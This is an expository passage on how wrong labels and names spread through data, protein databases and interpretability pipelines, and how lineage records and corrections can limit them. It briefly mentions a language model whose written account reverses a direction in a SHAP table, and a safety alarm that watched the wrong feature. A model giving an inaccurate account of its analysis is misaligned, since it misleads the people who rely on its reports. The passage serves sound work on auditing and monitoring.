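| Duke gene lists one row off | Missed | Looking up the named genes in the data |
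| Four genes that Duke's software had not selected | Located, if the record covers single genes | Running the software again |
| Language model that reverses a direction in its account | Missed | Comparing the account with the SHAP table |
| One label file that fits five Gemma SAEs | Prevented | Reproducing a few published activations |
| Base-model SAE on a chat model | Prevented | Comparing the full model names |
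| Different GELU behind OpenAI's neuron explanations | Located | Recomputing some activations |
| "Coffee" feature that fires on "coffin" | Missed | Testing words with similar spellings |
| "Deception" features that stay silent during lies | Missed | Testing on known lies |
| Activations saved under the wrong layer and sample | Missed | Extracting one activation again |
| Analysis that read an old results file | Prevented | Deleting old results before each run |

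A lineage record can prevent an error when two of its entries should match but don't, such as when an SAE is paired with labels made for a different SAE. In most of the cases it misses, the right program read the right file, but the wording was wrong.

A perfect record for the heart disease data would have linked each copy to the UCI documentation and preserved the reversed labels, which could even have made the labels look more trustworthy. But readers could at least have seen that the copies' labels shared one source.

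A lineage record would similarly have caught only one of the two Duke errors. It would have correctly shown that Duke's software produced the shifted list from the right data. But no step produced the four extra genes, so tracing one of them, ERCC1, back through the record would have turned up no source.

The German credit labels are "located" only if people record which copy they used, and many don't. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants saw an example from a simplified copy of the dataset, which the paper identifies by a link to Kaggle. The file behind that link can change, but a hash published with the link would let a later reader check whether they had the same file, and therefore the same labels.

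### Lineage compared with other checks

| Safeguard | Cost | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage records | Work to set up, then little running time if they cover only files and steps | Old files, exact duplicates, mismatched versions | Descriptions that were never true |
| Schema checks, which compare column names and types | Seconds per file | Missing, renamed or reordered headings | Correct headings over the wrong values |
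| Domain checks, which compare a direction or range with existing knowledge | An expert's time for each dataset | Reversed codes, implausible units | Errors that look plausible, and most features inside a network |
| Label tests | About $588 to score 100,000 labels by detection, and more for near misses | Labels that don't fit a feature's behaviour | Labels moved to another SAE after the test |

Apart from schema checks, which take almost no effort, the safeguard to add first depends on which errors are more common, and nobody has measured their proportions. Suppose a set of dashboards contains 100 naming errors, 30 from mismatched versions and 70 from false labels. A lineage system that catches 90% of the mismatches would find 27 errors, and a perfect one would find only three more. Label tests that catch half of the false labels would find another 35. If the proportions were reversed, lineage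 would find 63 errors and the label tests 15.

Test scores for labels also need a recorded lineage. In the invented pipeline, the label on feature 812 got a detection score of 0.9 in a test on SAE 9c41. After that SAE is replaced, the score is as out of date as the label, and only the lineage record shows this.

### When the record is incomplete or wrong

Real records have gaps, and nobody can fill all of them afterwards because a program discards most of what it computes. When Abramyan and colleagues reconstructed a published calibration of a measuring instrument, they could not recover seven of its 13 inputs from the published record. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) argues that there are no good ways to track data as it passes between Python libraries, and that following every variable in memory takes a lot of time and storage. This is a problem for interpretability,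 where separate libraries may run the model, the SAE and the labelling.

An incomplete record can still be useful. The query that found the replaced SAE needs three links: from the dashboard to its SAE, from the dashboard to its labels, and from the labels to their SAE. If each link has a 90% chance of being in the record, independently of the others, the query gives a definite answer for 0.9³, or about 73%, of dashboards. Someone has to check the rest by hand. Software can also suggest missing links. Dutkiewicz et al. (2026), in *Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology*, prepare databases for machine learning that looks for such links. The record should mark suggested links as guesses, or the next reader will take them for observations.

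Meta (2025) describes how it tracks data across a large company, using the example of the religion that users enter in Facebook Dating. Analysing code without running it produces false links, because some of the code never runs. Meta therefore also compares a sample of the values that enter and leave its systems. If "Atheist" goes in and "Atheist" comes out, the link is very likely real. If a list of two religions goes in and the number 2 comes out, nothing matches, and a person may have to decide whether the link is real. Interpretability pipelines have many steps of this second kind, because neither activations nor labels look like the text they came from.

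Meta's lineage system also depends on names. Before tracking anything, Meta spent several years making an inventory of what its columns contain, recording for instance that one called "identity" holds data on religion. If that entry were wrong, the system would follow the wrong data from the start.

Records can also be false because someone typed the wrong thing or changed an entry later. *NovaFabric* seals its records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and points out that OpenLineage assumes a trusted catalog. But if an entry was false when it was made, sealing it preserves the error. W3C's standard lets a record include who wrote it and when, so a reader at least knows whom to ask about it.

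To make false entries less likely, the program that loads an SAE should compute the hash from the file it loads, not copy it from a settings file that may be out of date. The team should also occasionally swap the SAE on a test dashboard deliberately, to check whether the query reports the change.

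## Correcting a wrong name after others have copied it

A lineage record can show which results used a wrong name, but usually only within one organisation. Other people may have copied the name into their own datasets, programs and papers. Whoever published the name can't edit those copies and often doesn't know where they are, so the copies stay wrong after the original is corrected. Biologists have struggled with this since the 1990s, because most descriptions in protein databases are copies.

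### Copies of copies in protein databases

A protein database stores each protein's sequence, its chain of building blocks, with an annotation that describes what the protein does. Determining a protein's function in a laboratory is slow, so when a new sequence arrives, software looks for similar sequences in the database and copies their annotation. This often works because similar proteins tend to have similar functions. Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025), in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, cite a 2017 count that found only about 7,000 of 214,000 enzyme annotations in UniProt, a major protein database, came from experiments.

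An annotation copied from a similar protein can be wrong because the two proteins have different functions, or because the original annotation was already wrong. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extends a model of this process that the group published in 2002. In the 2002 model, new entries get their annotations from similar existing entries, each with some probability of error, as the database grows. Audit summarises the main result as a systematic deterioration of the database's quality.

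A much simpler version shows why this happens. *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* reports how often a copied annotation was correct: for 46 of 47 proteins when the sequences were at least 80% identical, 85% of the time when they were 50% to 80% identical, and 61% below that. Take the middle figure. Suppose a database starts with 1,000 correct entries and doubles every year, and each new entry copies an existing one chosen at random. A copy of a correct entry is correct 85% of the time, and a copy of a wrong entry is always wrong. If a share q of the entries is correct now, the share a year later is

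q′ = (q + 0.85q) / 2 = 0.925q

After five years, 68% of the entries are correct, and after ten years, 46% are. If every new entry had copied one of the original 1,000, just over 85% would still be correct. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so all the extra errors come from copying entries that were themselves copies.

If one of the original 1,000 entries was wrong, an average of ten entries will have copied it directly over the ten years, and another 1,013 will have copied it indirectly. Correcting the original fixes one entry, and telling everyone who copied it directly fixes ten more.

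### How common the errors are, and how long they last

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how often enzymes from 37 well-studied families were labelled with the wrong function. It checked whether each of 7,255 sequences from four databases had the sequence patterns and particular amino acids that its stated function requires. In three of the databases, the average error rate was between about 5% and 63%, depending on the group of families. In Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that experts review by hand, it was close to zero for most families. Almost none of the sequences submitted to one large archive in 1993 were labelled with the wrong function, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005.

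These families were harder than most, because each has close relatives that carry out different reactions, so the rates don't apply to proteins in general. Other measurements also vary widely:

- Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated an error rate of 49% for annotations that relied on similarity and 13% to 18% for the rest.
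- Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 sequences from one class of enzymes in the laboratory and inferred that at least 78% of the class may have the wrong function.
- Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, found that experts reviewing ten bacterial genomes had changed the stated function of about 13% of the proteins. This is not quite an error rate, since some of those proteins had simply had no known function before. The researchers were also measuring the value of their own database.

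Few of the errors disappear by themselves. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong entries, 96% were unchanged and only three had a corrected function. This is partly because some databases are archives, meant to preserve what people submitted. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) explains that only the submitter can correct an entry in such an archive, and that a correction in one database doesn't always reach the entries that depend on it.

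In *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) followed individual sentences through successive versions of UniProt. More than 8,000 sentences remained elsewhere in the database after disappearing from the entries where they originated. In a sample of these, about 30% seemed to be wrong and 35% inconsistent with other entries.

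One of the best-documented cases is a naming error in the plainest sense. Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, traced it through these steps:

1. Researchers published the sequence of a yeast enzyme in 1991 under the name "ureidoglycolate hydrolase". The enzyme releases urea.
2. In 1992, the body that assigns official enzyme names gave the same name to a plant enzyme that releases ammonia.
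3. In October 1993, the Swiss-Prot entry for the yeast enzyme listed the plant enzyme's reaction. Software then copied it to thousands of related genes.
4. Researchers who worked out the three-dimensional structure of a related bacterial protein printed the reaction they found in the databases.
5. Databases then cited the structure as evidence for the reaction.

Most databases still contained the error 20 years later, although several papers had described the enzyme correctly. Comparing those databases with the paper on the structure would not have revealed the error, because they agreed.

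Pop and colleagues think such errors have had a limited overall effect on computational biology, perhaps because some errors cancel out and careful researchers run follow-up experiments. They add that this checking is expensive and that few people have tried to count the errors systematically.

### How far feature labels resemble protein annotations

Feature dictionaries resemble these databases in that software writes most of the descriptions and hardly anyone tests them. Descriptions in both can also be too specific. In the archive that Schnoes and colleagues examined most closely, 85% of the errors were annotations that named one particular reaction when the evidence supported only membership in a broad group of enzymes. Labels based only on a feature's strongest activations have a similar fault. Schnoes and colleagues recommend using the broader name until there is evidence for the narrower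 one, which would be sensible for features too.

But a labelling model normally reads examples of the feature's own activity, not the label of a similar feature, so an error doesn't spread from one feature to the next as the dictionary grows, and the calculation above doesn't apply. People copy the labels later, into dashboards, search tools and papers. Testing a feature on new text is also much cheaper than testing a protein in a laboratory.

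Copies of a wrong name are harder to find for features than for proteins. A protein has the same sequence in every database, so anyone can search for it, but a feature can be traced only through its SAE, which papers don't always identify fully.

Chains of copied labels, like those in protein databases, could still develop if people labelled each new SAE by copying labels from the most similar features in the previous one. If 85% of the transfers were right each time, about 61% of the labels would be right after three rounds (0.85³). Writing new labels for each SAE avoids this buildup of errors.

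### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

Withdrawals have failed in machine learning too. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets for recognising faces or people. The creators of two of the datasets had withdrawn them in April 2019, after critics raised ethical concerns. These were MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face images from Microsoft, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus.

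| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Still available on two other sites | Not found |
| Derived datasets still available with the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in 2020, in a sample of about a fifth of the papers | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is typical, papers from 2020 used the two datasets or their derivatives roughly 270 and 365 times, respectively. Most of these uses were of derivatives, which often have their own names. A cropped version of DukeMTMC for recognising the same person in different cameras was much more popular than the original.

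Nobody withdrew these datasets because of a wrong name. Some researchers may have known about the withdrawal and carried on, but others had little chance of finding out. Microsoft's only explanation for withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M was that "the research challenge is over", and its website for the dataset contained only filler text. DukeMTMC's page stopped loading. Taking down the pages also removed the official copies of the licences, which set the conditions of use. Those conditions can also get lost in copying. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but just 3 of the 21 repositories of models trained on it listed that restriction.

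More recently, Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for copies of mistakes that the European Union had officially corrected in its laws. A legal dataset for training language models still had the wrong text for 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections that the search could test (95.5%). On the wider web, Gracia confirmed copies of 124 such mistakes, 113 of them on sites that the EU doesn't run. A collection of scientific papers contained about 12,200 retracted ones, and nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction for 79% of them.

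Gracia also showed five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which version applies. With no other information, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version had a date and a heading that marked it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time.

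That last test was easy because the headings almost stated the answer, and it doesn't show what effect such headings would have in training data. One AI model made nearly all the classifications in the study, and Gracia co-founded a company that works on this problem. Still, the result supports putting the date and status of a correction next to the text, where a reader or a program will see them.

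### The SAEs that Google had not meant to release

The Gemma Scope collection has also had a withdrawal. *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5*, a change proposed by the user Aric, deleted some of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B because their learning rate was not the intended 0.00007. The learning rate controls how much training adjusts a network at each step. The deleted SAEs belonged to a set for studying feature splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. An earlier request, *Delete layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_427*, had covered a single folder.

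In the discussion, one maintainer suggested that SAELens should explain the deletion in its error message. The message could also give a commit hash, which identifies a saved state of the whole collection, so that anyone who wanted the old files could still load them. Another participant replied that Google had never meant to release these SAEs, and that the message was a separate matter. The first maintainer worried that people using the deleted files would run into confusing errors, but realised that many might not update SAELens and so would never see the message. The maintainers deleted the files, expecting little disruption, and agreed that an explanation would be nice to have.

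They were probably right about the disruption. A different learning rate doesn't make an SAE's features false, and a label that someone had tested on one of the deleted files would still fit it. But if a researcher compared a small SAE with a large one and the two had different learning rates, any difference in the results could come from either the size or the learning rate. The researcher would need to repeat the comparison, but would discover the problem only if they tried to download the files again and got an error, which wouldn't happen if they used a saved copy.

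### Replace, delete, warn or publish a new version

A publisher who finds a mistake has four basic options:

| Response | What a user of the old file notices | Can others re-run old results? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the file silently | Nothing, or numbers that no longer match | Only with a saved copy |
| Delete the file | An unexplained error, or nothing if they have a copy | Only with a saved copy |
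| Add a warning | The warning, if they visit the page or update the software | Yes |
| Publish a new version and keep the old one | Often nothing | Yes |

Silently replacing a file that other people cite is the worst choice, because two people can then use the same name for different contents without knowing it. Deleting the file makes sense when having the data is itself harmful, as with photographs of people who never agreed to their use. Even then, the publisher should keep the page up and explain there what the file contained and why it was removed. A wrong label rarely justifies deletion, since a later reader may need the old file to understand an old result.

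Keeping both versions is not enough either, since people still use the old German credit file. It is probably best to load the new version by default and keep the old one available by version number. A program that requests the old name should stop with a message explaining the change. The interruption will inconvenience some people, but the message will reach users who never read the page.

### A correction procedure

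1. **Fix the name and test the new one.** Use evidence from outside the faulty file. If two labels have changed places, correct both, or two items will end up with the same label.
2. **Keep the old version readable.** Give it a version number and a hash, and mark it as superseded.
3. **State the dates and the items affected.** Say when the wrong name appeared and when the correction took effect, and give the old and new wording for each item. Put this in a form that software can read, as well as in prose.
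4. **Find the dependants.** Inside an organisation, a forward lineage query does most of this. Outside it, search for the file's hash and the exact wording. An odd phrase is easy to trace: *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes 99 protein entries that contain the misspelling "Putaitve". A common label such as "plural nouns" is nearly impossible to trace this way.
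5. **Rerun only what the name changes.** Leave the other results alone, but correct any sentence that uses the old name.
6. **Mark published explanations.** Put the correction on the explanation itself and leave the old wording visible, so that people who relied on it can see what changed.

Sometimes nobody is left to correct the name. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups should be able to declare an abandoned benchmark out of date, publish a report explaining why, and keep a list of such cases. An outside group could do the same for an abandoned feature dictionary. It couldn't change the files, but people would have somewhere to check for known errors.

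### Which results need recomputing

In an invented dictionary, feature 300 responds to requests for passwords and feature 301 responds to cooking instructions, but their labels are swapped. A safety team searched for "password", found feature 301 and built an alarm on it.

For each result, the team should check whether a person, program or model used the wrong label to produce it. If someone added the label only when writing up the result, correcting the text is enough.

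| Published result | How the label was used | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's reconstruction error | Not at all | None |
| "The password feature, 301, fires in 9% of transcripts" | Only in the sentence | Change "password" to "cooking" |
| "Strengthening the password feature makes the model offer recipes" | Only in the sentence | Change the name and withdraw any claim that steering failed |
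| Detection scores for the two labels | The scoring model read them | Score both again |
| "The password alarm flagged 450 of 5,000 transcripts" | To choose the feature | Run the alarm again with feature 300 |
| "Security features have a total activation of 1.6" | To choose which features to add up | Add them up again |
| A summary that a language model wrote from the active labels | The model read them | Write it again |
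| "The model rarely asks for passwords" | The claim relied on the alarm | Review it after the alarm has run again |

The security total can be easy to recompute. Suppose it consists of 0.9 for feature 301 and 0.7 for two others. If feature 300 has an average activation of 0.2, the correct total is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, which the team can calculate from saved numbers. If both labels had belonged to the security group, the total wouldn't have changed. The team can correct the alarm without rerunning the model only if it saved the activity of every feature. If it saved only feature 301, it has to run all 5,000 transcripts through the model again. Neither correction requires retraining the SAE.

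Correcting the wording can matter as much as correcting a number. Percudani and colleagues point to experiments on a fungus that causes lung disease, in which researchers deleted the gene for the misnamed enzyme and interpreted the results as if the enzyme released ammonia. The measurements are still valid, but the explanation has to be based on an enzyme that releases urea.

Many name changes need no new computation. In the bacterial genomes that Caspi and colleagues reviewed, about half of the name changes in an average genome were only stylistic. Changes of function could have much wider effects, because BioCyc's software uses the stated functions to predict which chemical pathways a bacterium has. For one species, experts changed the function of an estimated 608 proteins, added 69 pathways and removed 74, though some of those changes came from new experimental evidence.

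The published note for the invented alarm could be as short as this: "Corrected on 3 March. From 10 January, features 300 and 301 of this SAE had each other's labels. The alarm used feature 301, which responds to cooking instructions. With feature 300, it flags 35 of the 5,000 transcripts instead of 450. We are reviewing those 35."
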